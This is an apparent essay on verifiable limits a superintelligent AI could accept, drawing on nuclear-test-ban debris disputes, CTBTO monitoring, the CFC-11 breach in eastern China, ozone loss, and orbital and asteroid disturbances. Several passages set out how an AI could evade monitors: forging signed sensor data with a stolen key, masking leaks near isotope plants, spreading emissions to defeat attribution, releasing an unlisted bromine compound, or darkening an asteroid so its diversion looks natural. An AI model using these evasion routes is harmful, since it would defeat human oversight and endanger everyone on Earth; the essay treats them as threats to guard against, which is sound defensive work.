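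Under the literal and attributable readings, the limit becomes stricter whenever instruments improve. That gives humans early warning, but it also counts harmless leaks as breaches. The health-based limit stays fixed and allows a party to release anything below it. A guarantee could combine the two approaches by setting a numerical cap on the dose people receive and requiring parties to explain any debris that humans detect, however little.

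### Leaks, protests and stock replies

The Soviet Union tested the clause on 15 January 1965, when it exploded a 140-kiloton device 178 metres under the bed of the Chagan River in Kazakhstan to make a reservoir. The explosion left a crater 408 metres wide. Nordyke reports that about a fifth of the radioactive products escaped into the air, and both the United States and Japan detected some of them over Japan. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (1965) announced the leak four days after the explosion and said the amounts detected would not expose anyone to measurable radiation.

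American officials correctly identified the country and the explosion but mistook its purpose, believing it was a weapons test that had leaked by accident. The Soviet government replied that too little had leaked to cause fallout abroad, which addressed the Russian wording of the treaty. The two governments exchanged several more messages and then dropped the matter.

The Soviet side also had a complaint that month. The United States had deliberately run a reactor until it destroyed itself, and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, pointed out that American newspapers had called this a nuclear explosion. American officials denied that it was one. According to notes in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, Dobrynin was not persuaded, though he had suggested earlier that both events might have been accidents.

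By the end of 1975, the United States had complained about debris from 22 Soviet explosions, three of them that year (State Department, *Telegram 301860 From the Department of State to the Embassy*). Russian statistics list only one of the 363 underground tests at the main site in Kazakhstan, Chagan, as having left identifiable fallout abroad (Adushkin and Leith, 2001, *The Containment of Soviet Underground Nuclear Explosions*). The two counts cover different sets of tests, but much of the gap probably comes from the difference between "debris" and "fallout". The same Russian statistics class about half of the 363 tests as incompletely contained, mostly because they leaked gas. At the Arctic site of Novaya Zemlya, 28 of 42 tests leaked gas.

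The Soviet Union usually replied that its authorities were taking measures to comply. In June 1975 an American diplomat answered that the United States expected the Soviet Union to succeed as well as try (the State Department's *Telegram 133038 From the Department of State to the Embassy*). The American reading fits the treaty's text, which forbids an outcome. A superintelligence could keep replying that it was taking measures, and humans might be unable to judge whether those measures were adequate.

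American tests leaked too. On 18 December 1970, a crack opened in the Nevada desert about three and a half minutes after a test called Baneberry, and Canada later reported debris that it thought probably came from the test. According to Keeny's *Memorandum From the Assistant Director of the Science and Technology Bureau*, Canadian officials raised this quietly and did not call it a violation. The AEC suspended testing for months and changed its procedures. Adushkin and Leith report that only two later American tests vented more than 1,000 curies, whereas early leaks, including Baneberry, had released more than 25 million.

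Both governments mostly kept the leaks out of the newspapers. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes a tacit "gentleman's agreement" not to publicise them, partly because publicity would have encouraged opposition to all testing. People living downwind had no part in that agreement. In a guarantee with a superintelligence, the officials who receive the measurements might have similar reasons to stay silent, such as fear of provoking it or a wish to protect some benefit it supplied.

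Making an accusation public without releasing the data is not much better. In March 1987 the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of a breach, but would not say where it had found the debris or how much it had found, because that would reveal how it gathered intelligence (The Press, *Soviet N-test attacked*, 1987). Russian scientists maintain that their tests from 1985 to 1990 show they had solved the containment problem. Nobody outside the two governments could have settled that disagreement from the announcement.

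Although the clause was imprecise and both sides broke it in small ways, it was still an obstacle to the projects that would have broken it most. Soviet engineers wanted to dig 65 kilometres of canal with several hundred nuclear explosives. They fired three in a trial in 1971, and the United States and Sweden detected the debris and protested. In talks between 1969 and 1976, the Soviet Union tried to replace what Nordyke calls the treaty's "detection-level" standard with radiation safety guidelines, but the two sides did not agree. Poor results from the trial and environmental opposition also counted against the canal. The AEC's chairman had also told the US Senate that a new canal through Central America would require renegotiating the treaty.

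### A network that shares its data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, including contained ones. It is not yet in force. In November 2025 it had 178 ratifications but still needed nine more from a list of 44 countries, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. The CTBTO in Vienna, which is preparing for the treaty to take effect, already runs most of the monitoring network, and 307 of the 337 planned facilities had been certified by that month.

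The network uses four technologies, described in *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*:

- 170 seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, which give an explosion's time, place and approximate size.
- 11 hydroacoustic stations listen for sound in the oceans, where it can travel thousands of kilometres.
- 60 infrasound stations detect air-pressure waves too low for people to hear.
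- 80 radionuclide stations filter particles from the air and measure their radioactivity. Half of them are also meant to detect radioactive xenon, and 16 laboratories support them.

Xenon matters because, as a noble gas, it hardly reacts with anything and can seep through cracks in rock that trap most other products. In a group of Soviet tunnel tests listed by Adushkin and Leith, radioactive gas took between nine minutes and 24 hours to reach the surface. Planners judged the network by whether it could detect a release of about 10¹⁴ becquerels of xenon-133 (one becquerel is one radioactive decay a second), which weighs only about 14 milligrams. A station must be able to detect roughly a thousandth of a becquerel in a cubic metre of air, or some 650 atoms. Natural radon gives outdoor air about 10,000 times as much radioactivity, so the network can detect leaked xenon at concentrations far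 too low to endanger anyone.

Stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which passes the data and its own analyses to member governments. The host country usually runs the station, so other governments need a reason to trust its data. Each station attaches a digital signature, a code computed from the data with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody altered the data afterwards. Seals and sensors on the equipment help to reveal tampering. But a signature can't show that the sensor measured normal conditions, so someone who heated the ground beside a thermometer would get a false reading with a valid signature. An AI might also steal the secret key and sign false data.

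Governments can compare the shared data with readings from their own instruments, a comparison the United States did not allow in 1987. But monitoring needs explicit permission. According to the National Security Archive, State Department officials worried in 1972 that a Pentagon programme to observe French atmospheric tests might count as taking part in them, which the 1963 treaty forbids. A guarantee should specify that nothing humans do to measure compliance can be a breach.

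### North Korean tests with and without gas

CTBTO says the network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea has declared. On 12 February 2013, 94 seismic stations and two infrasound stations recorded the third test. Explosions push rock outwards in every direction, while most earthquakes make it slip along a fault, so they produce different wave patterns. The signal came from almost the same place as the two earlier tests, and North Korea itself announced the explosion.

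No radioactive gas was detected until 55 days after the test, when a station at Takasaki in Japan, about 1,000 kilometres away, picked up two forms of xenon. Xenon-133 halves every 5.2 days and xenon-131m every 11.9, so analysts can use the changing ratio between them to estimate when they formed. In a sealed sample of only those two gases, 55 days would reduce the first to about a 1,500th of its original amount and the second to about a 25th. After a real explosion, decaying iodine keeps adding to both for a while, so analysts use a more complicated calculation. The ratio pointed to nuclear fission more than 50 days earlier. Wind models showed that air from the test site could have reached Takasaki at the right time. The gas may have escaped after workers opened a tunnel.

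After the second test, on 25 May 2009, the network found no radioactive xenon. The seismic evidence was good, with 61 stations recording an event close to the site of the 2006 test. A few thousand tonnes of ordinary explosive could in principle have produced similar waves, but few experts took that possibility seriously, partly because it would be hard to hide the delivery of so much explosive. The treaty provides for on-site inspections to resolve such doubts, but nobody can demand one until the treaty enters into force.

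If North Korea had been a party to the 1963 treaty, its 2009 test would still have been legal, because as far as anyone could tell no radioactive debris crossed its border. Its neighbours objected to the weapon far more than to any debris. A flux budget, which limits only what reaches Earth, would likewise fail to restrict anything still under construction.

Xenon readings can also be misleading, because some factories that make medical isotopes have released about a tenth of the network's 10¹⁴-becquerel benchmark in a day. A party that wanted to hide a leak could operate such a factory nearby. As with the collectors around the Sun, the better the leak was disguised, the more the guarantee would have to rely on inspecting the source.

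### A banned gas declines too slowly

CFC-11 is a gas once used to make insulating foam. Sunlight high in the atmosphere breaks it up and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. The Montreal Protocol limits the production and use of CFCs, and it required governments to end almost all production by 2010. Governments report their own production and use. Reported production of CFC-11 had been close to zero since 2006, although old foam and refrigerators continued to leak the gas.

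In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka and colleagues (2018) compared those reports with air measurements from remote stations run by NOAA, the US atmospheric agency. The concentration of CFC-11 fell steadily by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, then the decline slowed by about half. Using a simple model, they estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000, or about a quarter.

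A natural weakening of the winds that carry CFC-11 up to the altitudes where it breaks down could have made the gas last longer and decline more slowly, without any new emissions. Montzka and colleagues tested this with three-dimensional models and found that such changes might account for up to half of the apparent rise in emissions. But the changes could not easily explain why the difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by 50 per cent, as it would if someone in the north were releasing more. They also could not easily explain why air rich in CFC-11 at Mauna Loa in Hawaii had begun to contain more of other industrial chemicals.

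### Why the concentration kept falling

The breach never made the concentration of the gas rise. Concentration is a state variable, like the water level in a bath, while emissions are a flow, like the water from the tap. If the drain is open, the level can keep falling after someone turns the tap up slightly.

The simplest model treats the whole atmosphere as one well-mixed box. One part per trillion of CFC-11 then weighs about 24,300 tonnes, and the yearly change in concentration C is

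E / 24,300 − C / 50,

where E is emissions in tonnes a year and 50 years is roughly the gas's lifetime, so that about a fiftieth breaks down each year. In 2012 C was about 236 parts per trillion. The loss was therefore 236 / 50, or 4.7 a year. Since the concentration was falling by only 2.1, emissions must have added the other 2.6, which is about 64,000 tonnes a year.

The table holds those emissions constant and adds different amounts of secret production. Concentrations are in parts per trillion.

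| Extra emissions (tonnes a year) | Start | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 236 | 226 | 217 | 170 |
| 13,000 | 236 | 229 | 222 | 187 |
| 51,000 | 236 | 236 | 236 | 236 |

With 13,000 extra tonnes a year, the concentration after five years is only about one per cent higher than it would be without them, and it is still falling. A party could release almost four times that much before the decline stopped. If the Montreal Protocol had only capped the concentration at its 2012 level, even the case in the last row would comply.

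In the model, an error in the assumed lifetime affects the total emissions more than the increase. If the lifetime were 57 years rather than 50, the calculated emissions in 2012 would fall from 64,000 tonnes to about 50,000, a difference larger than the secret production. But the same error would apply before and after 2012, so it would mostly cancel out when calculating the increase. It would not cancel out if the lifetime changed during the comparison. An increase from 50 to about 56 years would slow the decline as much as the extra 13,000 tonnes, which is why the winds mattered so much to Montzka and colleagues.

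Slow change is also a problem for humans after a breach ends, because half of any excess gas would still be in the air 35 years later. A guarantee for the atmosphere therefore needs limits on concentrations and separate limits on how fast they may depart from their expected course. Humans should object when the flow of a long-lived gas changes, rather than wait for its concentration to pass a threshold.

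### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Remote stations can detect a global rise but can't do much to locate its source, because the gas is well mixed by the time it arrives. Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used two stations much nearer to industry: Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and Hateruma, a small Japanese island east of Taiwan. Instruments there measure the air every hour or two, often enough to catch short pulses of pollution.

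When the wind blew from eastern China, the stations recorded spikes of CFC-11 above the background level, and these spikes grew after 2012. Rigby and colleagues used weather records to trace where the air had been over the preceding days. They then calculated which map of emissions best reproduced the spikes, using four separate computer systems so that the result would not depend on any one of them.

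Emissions from eastern mainland China had risen from about 6,400 tonnes a year in 2008–12 to 13,400 in 2014–17. The increase of 7,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 3,000, came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The source of the rest remained uncertain, because large parts of the world had no station close enough to detect emissions.

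Interviews on the ground supported the finding. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese foam companies had admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives. The interviews identified individual companies, which air samples could not have done, but they could not have established total emissions.

Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that global emissions of CFC-11 had then fallen by 18,000 tonnes in one year, to about 52,000 in 2019, close to their level before the breach. In a companion paper, Park and colleagues found that eastern China's share had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes. Emissions there of carbon tetrachloride, which is used to make CFC-11, had declined a year or two earlier. This suggests that factories stopped making CFC-11 first and that recently made foam kept leaking it for a while. Some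 of the illegal gas is still inside foam in buildings and will escape over decades.

The case is probably the best precedent for attributing a change in the air to one source, and the repair took about half as long as the one on the Colorado River. This worked partly because the factories were clustered upwind of good instruments and nobody seems to have planned to evade detection. China's government also had reasons to act once the evidence was public, including its trade and its standing under the treaty. A superintelligence could spread its releases across many places in proportion to existing human emissions, or release a gas high in the atmosphere where no ground station would record a spike. Humans would then know that somebody was emitting the gas but not who.

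### Ozone and ultraviolet at the ground

Changing the air can also change the radiation that reaches people. If the ozone layer thinned, more ultraviolet would reach the ground, but an instrument measuring sunlight above the atmosphere would record nothing unusual. All the ozone overhead, if brought down to sea-level pressure, would typically form a sheet only about 3 millimetres thick.

Transmitted light falls exponentially as ozone increases, so a small loss of ozone can let through much more light at some wavelengths. At 0.30 micrometres, with the Sun overhead, normal ozone lets through about e⁻³, or 5 per cent, of the light. With 10 per cent less ozone, this rises to e^(−2.7), or 6.7 per cent, an increase of about a third. At 0.32 micrometres the increase is only 2 or 3 per cent, and visible light hardly changes. When ultraviolet is weighted by how strongly each wavelength burns skin,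 a 10 per cent loss of ozone increases it by roughly 13 per cent.

The floors and caps on sunlight discussed earlier would therefore need a matching cap on ultraviolet at the ground. Humans can check that cap independently. The Dobson spectrophotometer, which dates from the 1920s, measures ozone by comparing an ultraviolet wavelength that ozone absorbs strongly with one that it absorbs weakly. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin used such instruments in Antarctica to discover the ozone hole, which they reported in 1985. A NASA satellite had recorded it too, but the software had flagged the very low values as possible errors.

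A cap on ultraviolet at ground level would catch harm from substances that nobody had thought to ban. That is more useful than showing who is to blame, which the cap would not do because clouds, smoke and volcanic eruptions also change ultraviolet levels.

### Substances nobody is looking for

Humans now monitor a good deal of what is in the air, though mostly substances already known to matter.

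| What humans monitor | Main methods | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide | Air flasks, continuous analysers, satellites | Which party emitted the gas |
| CFCs, their replacements and similar gases, more than 50 in all | Mass spectrometers, which sort molecules by weight | Compounds not on the target list, and regions with no station downwind |
| Ozone | Ground spectrometers, balloons, satellites | The cause of a loss |
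| Smoke, dust and sulphate particles | Sunlight sensors, lasers, satellites | What a thin haze is made of |
| Radioactive particles and xenon | The test-ban network | Explosions that leak nothing |

This monitoring depends on steady funding. CTBTO (2026) described keeping its stations running over the long term as a central concern in 2025, even though the network was nearly complete.

CFC-11 was itself once unlisted. Companies had been selling it for about four decades when James Lovelock, who saw no conceivable hazard in it, measured it over the Atlantic in the early 1970s. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained the danger to ozone in 1974. In *Newly detected ozone-depleting substances in the atmosphere*, Laube and colleagues (2014) described three CFCs and a related gas that nobody had previously reported in the air. Emissions of the four had totalled more than 74,000 tonnes by 2012.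 Their effect on ozone was small, but they had been accumulating since as early as the 1960s.

A party that chose its substance deliberately could do much more damage. Bromine destroys about 60 times as much ozone per atom as chlorine, so adding five parts per trillion of bromine to the atmosphere would have roughly the effect of adding 300 parts per trillion of chlorine, about a tenth of all the chlorine now in the upper atmosphere. That would take about 70,000 tonnes of bromine, which industry produces in around two months. If the bromine arrived in an unfamiliar compound, instruments set to detect known compounds could miss it until ozone began to fall, when the gas would already have spread throughout the atmosphere.

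A guarantee could reduce this risk by banning releases based on their properties. For example, it might ban any artificial substance that lasts more than a few months in the air, unless humans had first tested it and agreed to its release. Humans could also store more air samples. Laube and colleagues traced the history of the gases they studied partly through samples from Cape Grim in Tasmania, which Australian scientists had been storing since 1978, and partly through old air trapped in Greenland's snow. With an archive, people can test old air for a substance they have only just learned to recognise and find out when it first appeared. An archive would protect them less against living contaminants, which can multiply after a release too small for any sampler to detect.

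## Dismantling Mercury and disturbing orbits

Every mass in the solar system pulls on the Earth, and no material can block that pull as a shade blocks sunlight or a filter blocks a gas. A guarantee therefore has to limit gravity's effects on the Earth, for example by capping how far its orbit may shift or how strong its tides may become.

Gravity has a flux in the mathematical sense, but capping it would be useless. By Gauss's law, the total gravitational flux through a closed surface depends only on the mass inside. If an AI parked a planet just outside a border around the Earth, the planet's pull would point outwards through the near side of the border and inwards through the far side. The two would cancel exactly, so the planet would add nothing to the total even if its gravity was flooding coasts.

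### Pulls and tides

A mass M at distance d accelerates the Earth by GM/d², where G is the gravitational constant. People on the ground would not feel this acceleration, because they would fall along with the planet. They would notice the tide, which is the difference between the pull on the near side of the Earth and the pull on its centre. This difference is about 2GMr/d³, where r is the Earth's radius, so doubling the distance cuts the tide to an eighth.

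The table uses the Moon as a yardstick for several things an AI could do with Mercury, which it might dismantle to build solar collectors. (These and the other orbital estimates below are original calculations unless a source is named.)

| Source | Pull on the Earth (m/s²) | Tide (m/s²) | Tide compared with the Moon's |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| The Sun | 5.9 × 10⁻³ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.46 |
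| Mercury's mass in an even shell around the Sun | 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.00000008 |
| Mercury's mass bunched at the point of its orbit nearest the Earth | 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0000003 |
| Mercury moved to a million kilometres from the Earth | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.26 |

An even spherical shell pulls on anything outside it as if all its mass were at its centre. Averaged over its orbit, Mercury's pull on the Earth is only about 13 per cent stronger than it would be if Mercury's mass were at the centre of the Sun. If an AI spread the whole planet into a shell around the Sun, inside the Earth's orbit, the Earth would drift outwards by about three kilometres and the year would lengthen by a little over a second.

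A lopsided swarm would pull harder when its heavy side faced the Earth, but still only about a seventieth as hard as Venus does at its closest. If the swarm orbited freely, its heavy side would circle the Sun every 88 days, as Mercury does now. Gravity is therefore a poor reason to object to dismantling Mercury. The loss of sunlight and the waste heat matter far more.

Moving the planet intact is more dangerous. At a million kilometres, just outside the border in the earlier example, Mercury would pull on the Earth two thirds as hard as the Moon does. If it passed at that distance, travelling at 10 kilometres a second, it could change the Earth's speed by up to 4.4 metres a second and the size of its orbit by up to 0.03 per cent. Sunlight would change by about 0.06 per cent, which is within the 0.1 per cent tolerance suggested for total irradiance. An AI would have little economic reason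 to do this, because raising Mercury to the Earth's orbit takes about 130 times as much energy as dismantling it.

A floor on sunlight gives only a little protection against a change in the Earth's orbit. A tolerance of 0.1 per cent would let the Earth move about 75,000 kilometres farther from the Sun. Humans can measure orbits far more precisely than that, so the guarantee should limit changes in the orbit directly.

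### How much disturbance the planets can take

Small changes to other planets' orbits could also endanger the Earth, but slowly. In 2009 the astronomers Jacques Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau simulated the next five billion years of the solar system 2,501 times, from slightly different starting points that all fitted existing measurements. Mercury's orbit became much more elongated in 1 per cent of cases, according to Laskar's review, *Is the Solar System Stable?* (2012). *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (2021) counts nine collisions between Mercury and Venus in these simulations, six between Mercury and the Sun, and one between Mars and the Sun.

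In one run the disturbance spread to Mars, and the whole inner solar system became unstable after about 3.4 billion years. Laskar and Gastineau ran 201 close variants of that case, and 48 of them ended with another planet hitting Earth.

*Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit despite chaotic behavior* (2015) questions whether those collisions were real. The Earth's orbit stayed stable in all 1,600 of its runs, and it suggests that the earlier program may not have followed Mercury's closest approaches finely enough. It also reports that the system became very stable after Mercury merged with Venus. Dismantling Mercury might therefore make the Earth's orbit slightly safer, although none of these studies tested that.

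Brown and Rein (2022), in *On the long-term stability of the Solar System*, examined how much a passing star must disturb the planets' orbits to affect their stability. They began each of 2,880 simulations with a passing star and then followed the planets for 4.8 billion years. In 960 runs the star's effect was too small to distinguish from numerical error, and four of these (0.42 per cent) became unstable, compared with 26 of the other 1,920 (1.35 per cent). The risk of instability began to rise clearly when the star had changed the size of Neptune's orbit by 0.1 per cent, and beyond that it was about ten times the usual level. When the change reached about 10 per cent, nearly every run became unstable.

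A 0.1 per cent change in Neptune's distance from the Sun is roughly 0.03 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, according to *Future trajectories of the Solar System* (2023), or 4.5 million kilometres. Making this change would take at least 1.5 × 10³⁰ joules, slightly less than dismantling Mercury, so an AI that could dismantle Mercury could also make this change. Neptune is 30 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so no plausible border around the Earth would include it.

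Kaib and Raymond (2025), in *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, ran five sets of 1,000 simulations in which each planet started within 2 centimetres of its listed position. With a realistic series of passing stars, five of 1,000 runs lost at least one planet within five billion years, compared with one run in a control set that reduced the stars' masses a thousandfold. These counts are too small to prove much, so Kaib and Raymond used two further sets to expose every system to a passage so strong that the Sun has only a 5 per cent chance of meeting one. About 11 per cent of these systems lost a planet, which implies an overall risk of 0.56 per cent. They found similar rates when they repeated another set with a different program.

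They also found that the direction of a change can matter more than its size. Neptune takes 1.96 times as long as Uranus to orbit the Sun. At a ratio of exactly 2, the two planets would line up repeatedly in the same places and their pulls would reinforce one another. When a star had lowered the ratio by 0.04, 3.8 per cent of systems later became unstable, compared with 58 per cent when it had raised the ratio by the same amount. A guarantee that capped only the size of a change would therefore need a separate rule against pushing planets towards such a ratio.

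### Chaos and attribution

These studies give odds because nobody can calculate the actual outcome. The inner solar system is chaotic, which means that tiny differences grow exponentially. An error in a planet's position grows roughly tenfold every ten million years:

error after t years ≈ starting error × 10^(t / 10,000,000).

An error of 15 metres therefore grows to 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, in 100 million years. Brown and Rein likewise put the limit of specific predictions at about 100 million years. Better instruments that reduced the starting error a thousandfold, to 1.5 centimetres, would extend this limit by only 30 million years.

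Chaos also means that a guarantee can't forbid changing the distant future, because everyone changes it all the time. Even a human spacecraft that nudges an asteroid slightly alters the asteroid's pull on the Earth, which could determine which side of the Sun the Earth is on in roughly 200 million years. Most such changes don't make a collision any more or less likely, so the guarantee should prohibit disturbances that raise the odds of harm.

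Breach has to mean the disturbance itself, measured when it happens, because humans could not wait for the harm before deciding who was responsible. In Kaib and Raymond's simulated systems that became unstable, the median delay between the star's passage and the loss of the first planet was about 1.7 billion years, with a range from a few million years to more than four billion. If a disturbance raised the risk of instability from 1 per cent to 10 and a collision followed, the disturbance would probably be the cause. But humans would have only one solar system to observe, and they would need a record of the disturbance from long before the collision.

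Chaos in the planets' orbits is only a small problem for a guarantee lasting a million years. Errors in predicted orbits grow by about a quarter in that time, so humans could still calculate where the planets should be and notice if one was somewhere else. Over hundreds of millions of years, guarantees of exact orbits become meaningless, though limits on risk would still make sense. Natural instability is also a minor threat to habitability. Kaib and Raymond put the chance that a passing star will change how long the Earth stays habitable at about 1 in 1,000, partly because the brightening Sun should make the planet too hot within about two billion years anyway.

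An alternative is to require the AI to keep the Earth's orbit within a permitted range, whatever causes a change. Humans would not have to prove who caused it, and because the effects of small pushes grow over time, early corrections could take little energy. But the AI would then have standing permission to move planets, and humans would find it hard to tell a correction from an attack whose effects came much later.

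### The Moon and the Earth's tilt

The tilt of the Earth's axis determines how sunlight is spread over latitudes and seasons. The tilt now varies between 22.1 and 24.5 degrees in a cycle of about 41,000 years, according to *Pre-LHB Evolution of the Earth's Obliquity* (2014). The Moon helps to keep the tilt steady. Its pull on the Earth's equatorial bulge makes the axis swing round like that of a spinning top, about once every 26,000 years. Without the Moon, this motion would be slower, and its period could match that of slow changes in the Earth's orbit, which would then tip the axis much further.

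In 1993 Laskar and colleagues estimated that a moonless Earth's tilt could range from 0 to about 85 degrees. They had mapped which tilts were chaotic, but not how quickly the axis would move between them. *On the Spin-axis Dynamics of a Moonless Earth* (2014) reports that Jack Lissauer and colleagues simulated the tilt directly over billions of years in 2012 and found that it stayed within a much narrower range. *Pre-LHB Evolution of the Earth's Obliquity* gives that range as 0 to 45 degrees. Losing the Moon would be less catastrophic than the 1993 result suggested, but a tilt of 45 degrees would still give most of the world far more extreme seasons.

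Such a change would leave the total sunlight reaching the Earth the same, so a floor on total irradiance would not prevent it. The guarantee could limit the tilt to its natural range and protect the Moon's mass and orbit. Anyone can check the tilt to a fraction of a degree by measuring the Sun's noon height at midsummer and midwinter and halving the difference.

### Measuring orbits and hidden masses

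Humans measure the Moon's distance by timing laser pulses bounced off reflectors on its surface. The round trip takes about 2.5 seconds, and each extra millimetre of distance adds 6.7 trillionths of a second. The best station, in New Mexico, measures the distance to within 1 or 2 millimetres, according to *Inspiralling Binary merger parameter reconstruction with lunar and satellite Laser Ranging* (2026).

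Until 2025, four stations tracked five reflectors left by Apollo and Soviet missions. *NovaMoon* (2026) reports that a commercial lander delivered a sixth, NGLR-1, in March of that year. Its single large reflector returns a sharper pulse than the older arrays of small ones. *Lunar laser ranging analyses of NGLR-1 data with PEP* (2026) finds that equipment at the French station in Grasse, rather than the reflector, now limits precision there. Individual pulses scatter by about 12 millimetres, so averaging 500 of them would reduce the random error to about half a millimetre. A reflector has no power supply or software to tamper with, so any country that builds a station can use it.

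Humans track the planets by timing radio signals to spacecraft. Signals to Mars orbiters give the planet's distance to within about a metre. ESA's *BepiColombo safely in Mercury orbit despite unexpected challenge* reports that a European-Japanese mission entered orbit around Mercury on 21 November 2026, so humans should soon have new measurements of the planet an AI might dismantle first. Neptune has no orbiter, and astronomers know its position only to within several thousand kilometres. That is still about a thousand times finer than the 4.5 million kilometres that Brown and Rein found to matter.

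Pulsar timing is a separate check. Pulsars are spinning dead stars whose radio pulses reach the Earth at very regular intervals. Astronomers convert the arrival times to those at the solar system's centre of mass so that they can compare pulses recorded at different points in the Earth's orbit. An error in a planet's mass makes the pulses from every pulsar seem to arrive early or late in a related pattern. *Measuring the mass of solar system planets using pulsar timing* (2010) used this pattern to measure the masses of the planets from Mercury to Saturn. *Studying the solar system with the International Pulsar Timing Array* (2018) measured the mass of Jupiter and its moons with an uncertainty of 3 × 10⁻¹¹ solar masses, less than a five-thousandth of Mercury's mass, and also set limits on unknown objects.

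| Method | Precision | What it might reveal under ideal conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Laser ranging to the Moon | 1 mm | An asteroid 5 km wide, hidden a million km from the Earth |
| Radio ranging to Mars | 1 m | 1/40,000 of Mercury's mass, spread into a shell for a year |
| Pulsar timing | 0.1 microseconds | The loss of 1/300 of Mercury's mass |

The first row follows from the tide formula, with the Moon's distance in place of the Earth's radius. A mass of 1.4 × 10¹⁴ kilograms a million kilometres away would pull unequally on the Earth and the Moon, distorting the Moon's orbit by about a millimetre. The second row comes from the small change in the Earth's average pull towards the Sun, which would shift the planet along its orbit by about a metre in a year. The third row comes from Mercury's pull on the Sun, which moves the Sun around a circle about 9.6 kilometres in radius, a distance light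 crosses in 32 microseconds. Turning Mercury into an even shell would remove this 88-day wobble from the pulsar data.

Detection limits are worse in practice, because unmapped asteroids also pull on Mars and pulsars have their own irregularities. Even so, at the growth rate implied by Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule for dismantling Mercury, radio ranging might detect the change roughly ten years before the planet was gone.

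Laser ranging works best for masses near the Earth, because a tide weakens with the cube of distance. Pulsar timing is better for distant masses, because they shift the centre of the solar system more than near ones do, but astronomers must observe for long enough to see the mass move along its orbit. *A dynamical approach in exploring the unknown mass in the Solar system* (2018) sets out a method for such a search.

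### Diverted asteroids

None of these limits would stop an AI from aiming an asteroid at the Earth. An asteroid pushed forwards along its orbit moves to a slightly larger orbit and takes longer to complete each circuit, so it falls steadily behind its old position. After time t, a change in speed Δv has shifted it by about 3 × Δv × t. For one centimetre a second and ten years, this gives

3 × 0.01 × 3.16 × 10⁸ ≈ 9.5 million metres,

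or 9,500 kilometres, about one and a half times the Earth's radius. That is enough to turn some near misses into hits.

A small asteroid's gravity would be too weak to reveal its approach. Dimorphos, which orbits a larger asteroid called Didymos, has a mass of about 4 to 5 billion kilograms, according to *New Post-DART Collision Period for the Didymos System* (2023). From a million kilometres away, it would pull on the Earth about 100 trillion times more weakly than the Moon does, and it would need to be about 30,000 times heavier for laser ranging to detect it at that distance. If it hit the Earth at 20 kilometres a second, it would release as much energy as about 200 million tonnes of TNT, enough to devastate a region. But averaged over the globe and a year, that energy would add less than a ten-thousandth of a watt per square metre, far below the 1-watt cap on added heat considered earlier.

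A border would forbid the impact, but the asteroid would cross a border a million kilometres out only about 14 hours before it struck.

Humans have already changed an asteroid's orbit. On 26 September 2022 NASA's 570-kilogram DART spacecraft deliberately hit Dimorphos, an asteroid that orbits Didymos, at about 22,500 kilometres an hour. The impact slowed Dimorphos along its orbit by 2.7 millimetres a second, according to *Momentum transfer from the DART mission kinetic impact on asteroid Dimorphos*, and shortened each orbit by 33 minutes. Rock thrown off by the impact acted like rocket exhaust and added substantially to the push. About four such impacts could change the speed of a lone asteroid of that size by one centimetre a second.

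The impact also changed the pair's path around the Sun. Makadia, Chesley and colleagues (2026), in *Direct detection of an asteroid's heliocentric deflection*, used radar and timings of stars disappearing behind the asteroids to measure a slowing of 11.7 micrometres a second, plus or minus 1.3. This was the first measurement of a human-caused change in a celestial body's orbit around the Sun. *Predictions for the Dynamical States of the Didymos System* (2022) had forecast 10.6 micrometres a second and concluded that the impact could not put the pair on course for the Earth. Scientific American's *NASA changed an asteroid's orbital path around the sun* converts the measured change to about 370 metres a year. That figure is speed multiplied by time, but the resulting change in the orbit shifts the pair about three times as far.

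The result is encouraging for asteroid monitoring, but the measurement took almost three and a half years, even though the target was well studied and its orbit changed at a known moment. A velocity change of one centimetre a second would be about 850 times larger and much quicker to detect if astronomers were already tracking the asteroid. Rivkin and Cheng (2023), in *Planetary defense with the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) mission and prospects*, wrote that tens of thousands of near-Earth objects are more than 140 metres wide and that astronomers had found fewer than half of them. An AI could move one that humans had not catalogued, and astronomers would have no earlier orbit for comparison.

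An impact leaves evidence. ESA's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026) reports that the Hera spacecraft found one face of Dimorphos flattened by a crater the size of a stadium. The asteroid is tumbling, and hundreds of boulders a few metres across surround it and its companion. Gentler methods would be harder to trace. Sunlight warms an asteroid, and the heat it radiates away pushes it slightly. This effect moved Bennu, an asteroid about half a kilometre wide, by roughly 160 kilometres in 12 years. An AI could change the push by lightening or darkening an asteroid's surface, and decades later the diverted asteroid might look like a natural threat.

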